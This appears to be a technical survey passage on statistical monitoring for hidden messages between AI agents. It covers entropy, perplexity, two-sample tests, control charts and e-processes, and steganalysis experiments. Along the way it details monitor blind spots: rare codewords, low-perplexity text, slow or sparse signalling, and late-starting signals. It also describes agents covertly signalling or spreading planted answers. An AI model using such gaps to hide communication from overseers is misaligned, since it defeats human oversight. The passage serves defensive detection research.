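The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two token distributions is zero only when they are identical, is the same in either order, and never exceeds 1 bit. It measures how much information one randomly chosen token gives about which of the two sources it came from. A monitor can compute it from two sets of messages without a model or special handling for words that appear in only one set.

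The drawback is that the divergence is not very sensitive to rare words. Gerlach and colleagues consider a case where some words in one text are replaced by new words with the same frequencies, and find that each replaced word contributes to the divergence in proportion to its frequency. If the replaced words make up 0.1% of the text, the divergence is 0.001 bits. *Generalized Entropies and the Similarity of Texts* (Altmann, Dias and Gerlach, 2016) shows more generally that words in a particular frequency range dominate each measure in this family. A codeword that appears once in a thousand tokens could matter a great deal to the receiver while barely changing the divergence.

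Sampling noise makes this worse, because even two finite samples from the same source almost always differ in their frequencies, which puts their divergence above zero. For two samples of $n$ tokens each, drawn from $K$ types, the average divergence is roughly $(K-1)/(4n)$ nats. (A nat is the unit of information based on the natural logarithm, and equals about 1.44 bits.) Two samples of 5,000 tokens from the same source, with 2,000 types, would therefore have an average divergence of about 0.14 bits, well over a hundred times the effect of the codeword.

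Collecting more text reduces the error only slowly, because it keeps bringing in new rare words. In natural language, the frequency of the $r$-th most common word is roughly proportional to $r^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ a little above 1. Gerlach and colleagues show that the error then shrinks as $n^{-(1-1/\gamma)}$. With $\gamma = 1.5$, halving it takes eight times as much text, compared with twice as much for a small fixed vocabulary. They recommend a variant of the divergence that gives frequent words more weight. Its error falls at the faster rate, but it makes rare codewords even harder to detect. *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (2023) derives the bias for the same family of measures. The most practical remedy is to split ordinary traffic into pairs of samples of the same size as those being tested, and use their typical divergence as the baseline.

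Steganography studies often also report a figure called KL divergence. Yan and colleagues describe a step-level version, which averages the relative entropy between the model's original next-token distribution and the one the hidden sender used instead. The experimenter who built the sender knows both distributions, but a monitor sees only the token drawn at each step, so a low published value doesn't directly show how many messages a monitor would need to detect the sender. A text-level version converts ordinary and steganographic sentences into lists of numbers and compares the two sets, assuming each follows a bell curve. It requires only the texts, but the result depends on how they are converted.

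### Entropy without a baseline

The *empirical entropy* of a message, $\hat H$, is the entropy of its own token frequencies, $\hat p_j$. It is the easiest of these statistics to use because it requires only the token identities and some idea of what value is normal. The even message scores 2 bits instead of 1.75, and the message with only A scores zero.

The swapped message has an entropy of 1.75 bits, the same as the ordinary one, because entropy depends only on the set of frequencies and not on which token has which frequency. The same is true of *collision entropy*, $-\log \sum_j \hat p_j^2$, and *min-entropy*, $-\log \max_j \hat p_j$, two other versions used in *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), a study of agents exchanging numbers while playing games. Covert messages in that study had lower entropy than random ones, so a monitor built on the assumption that hidden information looks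 random would check for a change in the wrong direction.

There is also a problem with estimating entropy from a short message. Some rare tokens won't appear, and chance makes the observed frequencies more uneven than the true ones, so the estimate is too low on average. Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, give a proof and the oldest correction, the Miller-Madow estimator, which adds the approximate shortfall back:

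$$\hat H_{\text{MM}} = \hat H + \frac{K-1}{2n} \quad \text{(in nats)}$$

For the four-token sender, the shortfall is about 0.01 bits in a 200-token message and 0.11 bits in a 20-token one. A short, ordinary message therefore looks more predictable than a long one from the same sender. If agents start sending shorter messages, their measured entropy will fall even if they choose words the same way as before. Comparing only messages of similar length avoids this.

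The correction stops working when the vocabulary is large relative to the message. With 100,000 types and 500 tokens, it would add 100 nats, or 144 bits, although the maximum possible entropy for that vocabulary is 16.6 bits. *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) describes the common adaptation of replacing $K$ with the number of distinct tokens that appeared. For a message with 250 distinct tokens out of 500, this adds a plausible 0.36 bits, but it ignores the tokens that didn't appear. The paper proposes a different starting estimate with a smaller bias.

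No general formula fully makes up for a shortage of data. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014) shows that, for the hardest distributions, the uncorrected entropy estimate becomes accurate only if tokens far outnumber types. If the two numbers grow in proportion, some error remains however large they become, and the Miller-Madow correction doesn't eliminate it.

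*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) estimated *mutual information*, the number of bits that one variable gives about another, in neural networks. With plenty of data per category, the Miller-Madow correction averaged 0.114 bits and made little difference. With sparse data, it averaged 3.739 bits and pushed some estimates as low as −3.169, an obvious error because mutual information can't be negative. The more sophisticated corrections in the same comparison also failed on sparse data, but their errors were harder to notice because the results looked plausible.

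Some estimators work better on language. Arora and colleagues drew samples of 100 to 100,000 words from frequency lists in five languages and compared six alternatives to the uncorrected estimate. The best one below about 2,000 words gives extra weight to words that a sample of that size would probably have missed. It overestimates entropy on larger samples, where a Bayesian method by Nemenman and colleagues generally did best. The choice of estimator had a large effect when Arora and colleagues repeated an earlier study of how strongly the grammatical gender of nouns is linked to the adjectives around them. In Italian, the measured link fell from 20% of its possible maximum to 11%, because part of the original link came from underestimated entropies.

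A monitor with a good baseline can often avoid having to estimate entropy. Checking whether a message fits known probabilities can take a few hundred tokens, while estimating an unknown entropy may take more tokens than the vocabulary contains. Empirical entropy is therefore most useful when a monitor has no baseline, or as a rough way to compare messages of equal length.

### Perplexity under a reference model

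Perplexity can take more context into account than the counts above, which cover at most a few neighbouring tokens. The monitor runs a reference model $Q$ over the message, and the average surprisal gives the perplexity, $\text{PPL}_Q$. This requires a model that returns probabilities for the message's tokens, and preferably the input that the sender had. Averaging matters because the probability of a whole message shrinks with every token. *Language Models for Novelty Detection in System Call Traces* (2023) applies the method to logs of programs' requests to an operating system, and uses perplexity rather than raw probability because its sequences vary greatly in length. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, notes that perplexity is infinite if the reference model gives zero probability to a token in the message.

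When the reference ignores context, as in the four-token example, the score has two parts:

$$\log_2 \text{PPL}_Q = \hat H + D(\hat P \,\|\, Q)$$

Perplexity rises if the message becomes more varied or moves away from the baseline. The even message has 2 bits of entropy and 0.25 bits of divergence, giving a perplexity of $2^{2.25}$, or 4.76. The swapped message has the usual entropy of 1.75 bits, so entropy alone doesn't reveal the swap, but 0.25 bits of divergence raise its perplexity to 4.

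The message with only A has the highest divergence in the table, at one bit, but its entropy is zero and its perplexity is only 2. A message can therefore differ greatly from the baseline and still look unusually predictable.

### Alarms for low perplexity

Perplexity filters often flag only high values. Such a filter would pass a message of 200 As, whose repetition gives it low perplexity. Rinberg and colleagues describe a filter that scores messages with a model trained on harmless traffic and flags any with unusually high perplexity, and the system-call detector uses the same rule.

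It would do so even though the sender would practically never write that message. The probability of 200 As in a row is $2^{-200}$, which is higher than the probability of any one ordinary message, about $2^{-350}$. But there is only one all-A message, and there are so many ordinary ones that together they account for nearly all of what the sender writes. Information theorists call the ordinary messages the *typical set*, which consists of the sequences whose average surprisal is close to the entropy of the source.

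Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, used this idea to explain a failure of image models. A model trained on pictures of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to its own training data, although it never generated house numbers. Another model, trained on pictures of clothing, gave its highest score to a completely black image. Their solution was to flag departures in both directions:

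$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H(p)\right| > \epsilon$$

Here $M$ is the number of items in the batch under test. To set $\epsilon$, they repeatedly drew batches of the same size from ordinary data the model hadn't trained on, and measured how far the average usually strayed from the entropy. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) sets its upper and lower limits by the share of normal examples that fall outside them, which is the false-positive rate.

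For the four-token sender, 99% of ordinary 200-token messages have a perplexity between about 3.0 and 3.7. The even and swapped messages are above this range and the all-A message is below it, so a two-sided alarm catches all three. For 20-token messages, the range widens to roughly 2.4 to 4.7. The all-A message would still fall outside it, but a swapped message with a perplexity of 4 wouldn't.

The perplexity test misses the message made of A and C even at 200 tokens. The message uses A more often than the baseline does, which lowers the average surprisal, and replaces the other tokens with the less likely C, which raises it again. Its perplexity is exactly 3.36, but its relative entropy is 0.80 bits. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't reliably detect a different source if everything that source typically produces also falls within the model's typical set. The message's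 chi-square score is 181, so adding simple counts to the perplexity test makes it detectable.

A lower limit also causes false alarms, because agents often copy file contents back to each other or fill in a fixed template, and both produce very predictable text. The monitor would need separate limits for these messages, as it does for other differences in task and format.

### Short anomalies in long messages

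Perplexity averages over the whole message, so a brief anomaly can barely change it. Suppose a stretch of 20 tokens in an ordinary 1,000-token message from the four-token sender is replaced with Cs and Ds. Each of these has a surprisal of 3 bits, so the perplexity within the stretch is 8. But the average surprisal for the whole message rises only from 1.75 to 1.775 bits, and the perplexity from 3.36 to 3.42. Chance alone often causes a difference of that size.

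*On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation* (2026) deals with the same problem in speech, where a sudden change in the sound affects only a short part of a recording. One of its alternatives slides a window of $\delta$ tokens along the sequence and keeps the highest average:

$$\max_i \; \frac{1}{\delta}\sum_{t=i}^{i+\delta-1} -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

A monitor could also keep the lowest average, to find a suspiciously predictable passage. Either version creates many more chances for a false alarm, since a 1,000-token message contains 981 windows of 20 tokens, so the threshold should come from the most extreme window in ordinary messages of the same length, not from random windows. A short window suits a concentrated signal, but a signal spread thinly over the message may show up only in the overall average.

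*An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text* (2023) tests each sentence separately to find where someone has edited a model's writing. Tokens near the start of a sentence are harder to predict, so short sentences have higher average surprisal than long ones. The method therefore compares each sentence with others of the same length and reports the share whose surprisal is at least as high. The first sentence of a paragraph also tends to have higher surprisal, but the method doesn't correct for this. A monitor that ignored these effects would probably flag brief greetings and opening lines.

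### Different reference models

A perplexity score depends on both the message and the reference model. If the reference model gave each of the four tokens a probability of 0.25, every possible message would have a perplexity of 4, and the score could not distinguish between them. If it had the probabilities of A and B the wrong way round, ordinary messages would score 4 and the swapped message 3.36, so the monitor would flag the ordinary messages and pass the swapped one.

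Another reason scores from different models aren't directly comparable is that different tokenizers can divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, so the scores are averages over different units. Dividing the total surprisal by the number of characters gives a fairer comparison.

The same model can also give different scores depending on how much context it receives. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a 4,500-token document and a model that can read 2,048 tokens at a time. Splitting the document into separate pieces makes the model predict the start of each piece without the text that came before, which raises the perplexity. Overlapping pieces reduce this effect but require more computation. Messages between agents are often short, so most of their tokens have little text before them, and leaving out the preceding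 conversation can change the score more than a hidden signal would.

Yan and colleagues say that researchers should treat perplexity and KL divergence computed from language models only as approximations, because nobody has the true distribution of human writing. An operator that monitors its own agents can use a better reference, the sender's own model. If it uses a different model, it should at least keep that model, its tokenizer and the amount of context fixed, and recompute its thresholds whenever one of them changes.

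## How does a monitor tell a lasting change from chance?

Suppose the data agent wrote "contains" in 2 of 20 replies last month and in 10 of 20 this week. The agent may now use the word more often in general, or this week may be unusual. The scores described so far measure how far apart the two batches are. The monitor must also estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference that large, and check whether the difference persists.

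### Permutation tests

A *two-sample test* checks whether two batches came from the same distribution, without knowing what that distribution is. One such test is the *permutation test*, in which the monitor pools all 40 replies, shuffles them, splits them into two new batches of 20, and measures the difference again. If nothing has changed, the labels "last month" and "this week" are arbitrary, so the difference between the original batches should be typical of the differences between shuffled ones.

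The word "contains" appears 12 times in the pile, and only about 1.4% of shuffles divide those uses at least as unevenly as 10 to 2. This share is the *p-value*. A monitor that flags p-values of 0.05 or less has a false-positive rate of at most 5%, and it would flag this week's batch.

The shuffling has to account for the type of task and the conversation each reply came from. If the agent had more spreadsheet tasks this week, shuffling across all tasks could make the new workload look like a new way of writing. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a method for checking which model is behind a commercial service, avoids this by shuffling only among replies to the same type of request. Replies from one conversation also tend to resemble each other, so the monitor should move whole conversations together. Otherwise, one long exchange would count as many independent pieces of evidence.

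### Comparing whole messages

Counting "contains" works only if there is already a reason to check that word. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) instead compares whole messages using a *kernel*, a function $k$ that measures how similar two messages are. A simple kernel for text counts the positions where both messages have the same token. "The file has 212 rows." and "The file contains 212 rows." have six tokens each and agree on five, so their similarity is 5.

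MMD, in the squared form used here, compares the similarity within each batch with the similarity between batches:

$$\text{MMD}(P, Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(x, x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y, y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x, y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are messages drawn from $P$, and $y$ and $y'$ are messages drawn from $Q$. Suppose the agent sends only those two sentences, using "has" 90% of the time under $P$ and 50% under $Q$. The average similarity is 5.82 within $P$, 5.5 within $Q$, and 5.5 between them, so the MMD is 0.32. The MMD would be zero if the distributions were identical. As before, shuffling the messages shows how large a value chance alone produces.

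The choice of kernel determines what the test can detect. A kernel that gives 1 to identical messages and 0 to all others can detect any difference, given enough messages. But a small batch of long messages may not contain the same message twice, so the test would have no matches to count. The position kernel also uses partial matches, but it misses some differences because it effectively adds up the differences in token frequency at each position. For example, the MMD would stay at zero if the agent began writing "has" only after "The file" and "contains" only after "This file", while using each word as often as before.

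### How much these tests detect

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced this use of MMD to check whether companies serve the models they advertise. A company can save money by *quantizing* a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits, but this slightly changes what the model writes.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. The models continued 25 short Wikipedia excerpts in five languages, writing up to 50 tokens each time. With an average of 10 samples per prompt, the test had a median detection rate, or *power*, of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models, at a false-positive rate of 5%. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each a particular Llama model offered by a particular company, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

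In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) got much weaker results with the same test, also using 25 Wikipedia prompts and 50-token replies. When 8-bit versions replaced smaller models, the test's power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, which a test that raised alarms at random would also reach. The test did better on larger models, but its power fell to about 5% when only a fifth of the replies came from the substitute.

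These results are hard to reconcile completely. The median from Gao and colleagues covers several kinds of alteration, while Cai and colleagues tested only 8-bit quantization. This difference doesn't fully explain the gap, because Gao and colleagues found that their test was weak only against 16-bit versions. An operator should therefore measure a test's power on its own models instead of relying on a published figure.

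The drop at one reply in five occurs because this form of MMD is proportional to $p^2$, where $p$ is the share of the traffic that changes. In the example with two sentences, an agent that signals in a fifth of its replies uses "has" 82% of the time overall, and the MMD falls from 0.32 to 0.0128, or 4% of its earlier value. A sender that signals only occasionally is therefore much harder to detect this way than the share of affected messages suggests.

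### Ranking a reply among alternatives

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) compare replies from the service under test with replies from a trusted copy of the model. For each of 100 prompts, they take one reply from the service and 100 from the trusted copy. They score every reply by its *log-rank*. To calculate this, they find each token's place in the trusted model's list of tokens from most to least likely, take the logarithm of that place, and average over the reply.

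The test records where the service's reply falls among the 100 others. If its score is higher than 90 of theirs, its rank is 0.9, and a random draw settles ties. When the two models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test sorts the $n$ ranks from the smallest, $r_1$, to the largest, $r_n$, and measures how far they are from even spacing:

$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(r_k - \frac{k - 0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

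Zhu and colleagues ran this test and MMD on the same number of replies from the service. They varied the share of replies that came from a quantized substitute from 0% to 100%. The table shows the average detection rate over that range.

| Substitute | Rank test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 4-bit | 39% | 21% |
| Llama, 4-bit | 64% | 63% |
| Mistral, 4-bit | 59% | 50% |
| Gemma, 8-bit | 5% | 4% |
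| Llama, 8-bit | 13% | 16% |
| Mistral, 8-bit | 5% | 9% |

The rank test did better than MMD on all three 4-bit models, but neither test was reliable on the 8-bit ones, which agrees with the low power that Cai and colleagues found. The rank test was also less sensitive to trivial formatting. One commercial service left out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every later character by one position, and MMD flagged it in every trial. After Zhu and colleagues put the space back, MMD flagged the service in 21% of trials, close to the rank test's 19%.

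An operator with a trusted copy of the sender's model could apply the rank test to messages between agents by generating 100 alternatives to each logged message. This would take a lot of computation, and the test reduces each message to one number, so some changes in wording would leave the score unchanged. Karvonen and colleagues add that both tests check only whether replies fit the model's distribution, and many different replies do.

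### Repeated testing

All these tests are designed to be run once. A monitor that tests a new batch every day will eventually get an unlucky one. If each test has a 1% false-positive rate and the batches are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 tests is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

The operator could lower the false-positive rate of each test to 0.01%, which would keep the total risk of a false alarm across 100 tests below 1%. But the operator would have to choose the number of tests in advance, and each test would be less sensitive. If monitoring has no end date, any fixed false-positive rate per test will eventually produce a false alarm.

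Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured this problem in systems where one language model, the judge, scores another's output. Teams often check whether the judge still agrees with human ratings by rerunning a standard test at the 5% level on a window of recent scores each time a new score arrives. This practice raised a false alarm 75% of the time in streams of scores where nothing had changed. In streams with a real change, 16 of its 60 detections came before the change.

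### Control charts and CUSUM

Engineers faced the same problem when they monitored factory production. Walter Shewhart's *control chart* plots a measurement over time and raises an alarm when it leaves the range

$$\hat\mu \pm k\hat\sigma$$

where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of past measurements. With $k = 3$ and measurements that follow a bell curve, about 0.27% of ordinary points fall outside the range, or one in 370.

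Suppose the data agent writes either "has" or "contains" 100 times a day, and normally writes "contains" 10% of the time. The standard deviation is 3 percentage points, so the chart's limits are 1% and 19%. If the agent's underlying rate rises to 13%, the chance of exceeding 19% on any one day is only about 3%. Detecting the change will take about a month on average, because each day is tested separately and a long run of slightly high values doesn't count.

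The *cumulative sum* method, or CUSUM, adds up these small excesses. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, cites a 1954 paper by E. S. Page as a starting point for this kind of change detection. A version that looks for increases is

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - a)$$

Here $z_t$ is the number of standard deviations by which today's measurement exceeds the normal average, and $a$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. With $a = 0.5$, the sum tends to fall on normal days, and it can't go below zero. After the rise to 13%, $z_t$ averages 1 and the sum gains about 0.5 a day. It would cross an alarm level of 5 after about 10 days, a third of the time the control chart took.

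CUSUM still raises false alarms eventually, so operators set the alarm level to make them rare enough. This can make the test miss more real changes. Li calibrated a close relative of CUSUM, the Page–Hinkley test, to limit false alarms over a fixed period. The test stayed within the limit, but when the judge became more lenient, it detected the change in only 8% of runs.

### Baselines that move

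Both methods need a normal average, but agents that learn from each other change their behaviour for good reasons. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, studied this with five simulated agents that shared answers to 50 questions. The correct answers to ten of the questions changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning. At each step, the researchers asked every agent the questions, converted the replies into numerical vectors, and condensed the differences between time points into a single number for the whole group.

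A chart with fixed limits, based on steps 100 to 300, soon raised repeated alarms because the agents had learned new answers. An adaptive chart, which recalculated its limits from the previous 200 steps, mostly avoided these alarms. Helm and colleagues then had one agent start giving a planted answer at step 400. The adaptive chart clearly detected the change when the agent made it within 10 steps, but largely missed it when the agent took 800.

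A proof shows that an adaptive chart can detect a sudden, lasting shift only until its window has filled with data from after the shift. After that, its alarm rate returns to the ordinary false-positive rate. CUSUM has the same weakness if it takes its average from recent data.

The larger experiments simulated up to 100,000 agents to match the size of agent-only social networks such as Moltbook. These runs used a simple rule in place of language models, and Helm and colleagues did not test the charts on Moltbook itself. In one configuration, 100 compromised agents among 100,000 spread the planted answer to 57% of the others, with no more alarms than in a clean network. In a setting with fewer questions, a single compromised agent spread the answer to all the others, and alarms became 40% to 80% more frequent in networks of at least 1,000 agents.

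Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate all legitimate learning and catch every slow adversary. This seems plausible for a monitor that has only the measurements. An operator who also has records of new tasks and updates could move the baseline only after finding an explanation for the change. That takes staff time, and an explanation that fits the records may still be wrong.

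### E-processes

An *e-process* is a running score of evidence that a monitor can check after every message while keeping the total risk of a false alarm below a set limit. The monitor first chooses an event to watch for, such as a perplexity above some threshold. Let $A_t$ be 1 if the event happens in message $t$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $q$ be the highest rate at which innocent messages trigger it. The score $M_t$ starts at 1, and each message multiplies it by a factor:

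$$M_t = M_{t-1} \times \big(1 + \lambda(A_t - q)\big)$$

The number $\lambda$ works like the size of a bet that the event will happen. It must be between 0 and $1/q$ so that the score never becomes negative, and the monitor must choose it before seeing the message. With $q = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 2$, a message with the event multiplies the score by 2.8, and a message without it multiplies the score by 0.8.

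If the true event rate is $r$, the average factor is $1 + \lambda(r - q)$. For innocent traffic, $r$ is at most $q$, so the average factor is at most 1. In the example, it is 1 when $r = 0.1$, because $0.1 \times 2.8 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 1$. Whatever happened earlier, the next bet therefore does not raise the score on average, so the expected score never exceeds its starting value. A process that never goes below zero and is never expected to rise at the next step is a *nonnegative supermartingale*.

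The limit on false alarms follows from *Ville's inequality*. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches $1/\alpha$, and otherwise stops after $n$ messages. Stopping early can't turn a series of unprofitable bets into a profitable one, so the expected score at the end is still at most 1. Every run with an alarm ends with a score of at least $1/\alpha$, and every other run ends with at least zero. Therefore

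$$1 \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}[M_{\text{end}}] \;\geq\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\Pr(\text{alarm within } n \text{ messages})$$

and the probability of an alarm is at most $\alpha$. This holds for every $n$, so it also limits the risk over an indefinite period. With a threshold of 100, innocent traffic has at most a 1% chance of ever causing an alarm, compared with the 63% chance from 100 separate tests.

Now suppose a hidden signal raises the event rate to 0.3. The score is a product, so its typical growth depends on the average logarithm of the factor:

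$$0.3 \ln 2.8 + 0.7 \ln 0.8 \approx 0.153$$

At that rate, the score reaches 100 after $\ln 100 / 0.153$, or about 30 messages. Nine events in 30 messages give a score of 98, while three events, the number expected from innocent traffic, give 0.05.

The choice of $\lambda$ affects how quickly the evidence grows. Setting the derivative of the average logarithm to zero gives the best value:

$$\lambda^* = \frac{r - q}{q(1 - q)}$$

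This is 2.22 in the example, so 2 was a good choice. At the best value, the growth per message equals the relative entropy of the signalling rate from the innocent rate.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues use an e-process on replayed output. Because $r$ is unknown in advance, they estimate it from earlier replies and set $\lambda$ to zero if the estimate is no higher than $q$. They also cap $\lambda$ so that no single reply can cut the score by more than half. A poor estimate delays detection but doesn't affect the limit on false alarms.

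An e-process can be slow to detect a signal that starts late. With $\lambda$ fixed at 2, the score typically falls below one trillionth after 300 innocent messages. A new signal would then need about 220 messages to trigger an alarm, instead of the 30 it would need at the start of monitoring. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues mention *e-detectors*, which keep starting new e-processes so that earlier innocent traffic doesn't keep the score low. E-detectors limit how often false alarms happen on average, which is a weaker guarantee than a 1% limit on the risk of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period.

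The guarantee also depends on $q$. If a new task raises the innocent event rate from 10% to 20%, the score will grow just as it would for a signal, typically reaching 100 after about 170 messages. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues use an upper confidence limit for $q$ instead of the observed rate, which allows for sampling error in the calibration data but not for a later change in the agents' work.

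### Rare signals and false alarms

The rarer hidden signals are, the larger the share of alarms that are false. Suppose 1 message in 10,000 carries a hidden signal, and a monitor has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate. Out of a million messages, 100 carry a signal and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent ones. The share of alarms that are real is

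$$\frac{90}{90 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%$$

An investigator would have to read about 112 flagged messages to find one with a signal. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for half of the flagged messages to contain a signal.

The monitor could run a second test on the flagged messages. If the second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, 81 real signals and about 100 innocent messages would remain, so 45% of the alarms would be real. In practice the errors would probably overlap, because a message in an unfamiliar format can have both high perplexity and unusual token counts.

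Pooling evidence over a whole conversation often works better than judging each message alone. Suppose an operator runs a separate e-process for each of 1,000 pairs of agents. With a threshold of 100, the operator should expect at most 10 false alarms in total, however long the monitoring lasts. Raising the threshold to 100,000 reduces the chance of any false alarm across all pairs to at most 1%, but in the earlier example, where the signal was present from the start, detection would take about 75 messages instead of 30. A sender who needs only one or two messages may finish long before the alarm.

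### Causes of drift

None of these methods identifies the cause of a change, and many innocent events can set off an alarm. Xie's examples include model updates, new kinds of prompts, different users, and changes to the tools or documents that a system relies on. Moving to another hosting company can also set one off. Karvonen and colleagues cite evaluations of companies serving the model Kimi K2, in which some companies' versions used tools in ways that were only 61% to 72% similar to a reference version.

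A new *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, can trigger a false alarm by itself. Wang and colleagues added system prompts to otherwise unchanged models and tested whether each was still the same model. MMD wrongly reported a different model in 67% of cases, and the rank test in 53%. Their own method, which is based on which of several equivalent tools a model chooses, was wrong in 7%. An operator who changes an agent's instructions should therefore expect alarms from text-based tests soon afterward.

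The change may also be in the monitor. If a language model judges the messages, as in the Emergence experiment, an update to the judge can look like a change in the agents. To detect this, Li has the judge regularly rescore a fixed set of examples that humans have rated. Changes in the agents can't affect these examples, so a shift in their scores suggests that the judge has changed. Li runs one e-process on the examples and another on the live traffic. The method attributes the change to the judge if the examples trigger an alarm before the live traffic does, or within a set period afterwards. It correctly identified a silent update of the judge in all 60 runs, and a stricter scoring prompt in 110 of 120.

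A similar check can help narrow down why a sender's messages have changed. Gao and colleagues note that their test can compare a service with its own earlier output, so an operator could ask the agent the same questions every week, each time in a fresh conversation. If the answers change, the likely cause is the model, its settings or its standing instructions. If they stay the same while the live traffic drifts, the cause is more likely something the agent has received, such as a new task or an arrangement with another agent.

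## Which hidden signals have these statistics detected?

Most of the evidence that statistics can detect hidden signals comes from experiments where researchers planted the signals themselves, because an alarm on live traffic doesn't prove that anyone was signalling.

### Early text generators

Yan and colleagues trace modern steganographic text generators to 2017. These systems used hidden bits instead of chance to choose the next word from several likely ones. Hiding more bits per word required choosing among more words, including less likely ones, so the text's perplexity tended to rise.

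For example, if the four-token sender from earlier uses all four tokens equally often, it can send 2 bits per token, and its perplexity rises from 3.36 to 4.76. If it uses only A and B, equally often, it can send 1 bit per token, and its perplexity falls below normal, to 2.83.

The slower signal looks more fluent than ordinary text, but token counts reveal it sooner than they reveal the faster signal. Tokens C and D never appear in the slower signal, so its relative entropy from the baseline is 0.5 bits per token, compared with 0.25 for the faster one.

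Generators that hide messages in text face a conflict between looking natural to a reader and matching the statistics of normal text, as Zhong-Liang Yang and colleagues described in 2021. People regularly write words to which a language model assigns low probability. A generator that avoids those words produces smooth text with too few unlikely words, which a statistical test can detect. Adding more of them makes the statistics more normal but can make the text read worse. For this reason, Yan and colleagues note, several studies report the difference in perplexity between text with hidden messages and ordinary text instead of treating the lowest perplexity as the best.

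In *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained copies of GPT-2, an early language model, on tweets, movie reviews and news, then hid messages in the models' output. They used three methods: Huffman coding and arithmetic coding, which alter the model's word probabilities, and adaptive dynamic grouping (ADG), which aims to preserve them. Huffman text had less than half the perplexity of human-written reviews and news, and about two-thirds that of human tweets. A filter that flagged only high perplexity would therefore have missed it, although older classifiers detected it more easily than text from the other two methods.

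### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from labelled examples to separate two kinds of text. Bai and colleagues sampled 10,000 human sentences from each corpus and 10,000 generated sentences for each hiding method. They used three-fifths for training and one-fifth for the final test. They compared seven older neural networks with Llama, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned Llama by training a small add-on less than 0.1% of its size. Half of the test sentences carried a hidden message, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

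| Corpus | Writer or method | Average perplexity | Best older classifier | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | People | 254 | | |
| | Huffman | 119 | 82% | 91% |
| | Arithmetic | 262 | 74% | 89% |
| | ADG | 256 | 73% | 89% |
| News | People | 254 | | |
| | Huffman | 110 | 79% | 90% |
| | Arithmetic | 242 | 71% | 88% |
| | ADG | 249 | 72% | 88% |
| Tweets | People | 946 | | |
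| | Huffman | 635 | 72% | 82% |
| | Arithmetic | 1,016 | 68% | 79% |
| | ADG | 1,100 | 67% | 78% |

The absolute perplexities are uncertain, because elsewhere in the paper Bai and colleagues give figures of around 1,000 for the human reviews and news.

Accurate detection depended on fine-tuning. Without it, Llama's accuracy was between 49% and 54%, and ChatGPT, given 32 labelled examples in its prompt, scored between 49% and 70%.

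These accuracies would still be far too low for monitoring rare signals. The fine-tuned Llama's reported accuracy and detection rates imply false-positive rates of about 10% to 25%. In its best result, on movie reviews with messages hidden by Huffman coding, it detected 92% of the hidden messages and flagged 10% of the sentences that had none. If one message in 10,000 carried a signal, as in the earlier example, it would raise more than 1,000 false alarms for each signal it detected.

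The fine-tuned models were also more accurate on longer sentences. Their accuracy was below 80% on sentences of under 10 tokens and at least 90% above 20 tokens, and they made no errors above 70 tokens. Among sentences of the same length, they misclassified the more fluent ones more often. One false alarm was a genuine tweet that consisted only of the word "Yay". Many messages between agents are similarly short, like the data agent's reply about the file.

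Newer detectors build on the same idea. Yan and colleagues describe STLC-KG, a 2025 system that combines a language model with a database of commonsense facts to find logical inconsistencies in social media posts. But only five of the 60 detectors in their August 2026 survey are based on large language models. Most of the 60 were tested on at least one of the same three collections of movie reviews, tweets and news, all from 2017 or earlier.

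Researchers who develop new hiding methods tend to test them against old detectors. The five they use most often date from 2019 and 2020, so a method's success against them doesn't show that it would evade a current detector. Some hiding methods are easier to catch than their statistics would lead one to expect, because many experimental generators stop as soon as the hidden message ends, often leaving the text unfinished.

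### Models told to hide a message

Current chatbots can hide short messages without a purpose-built generator. *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski et al., 2025) tested whether models could pass encoded messages and use encoded reasoning, and whether a monitor noticed. A message counted as a failure if the receiver couldn't reconstruct it.

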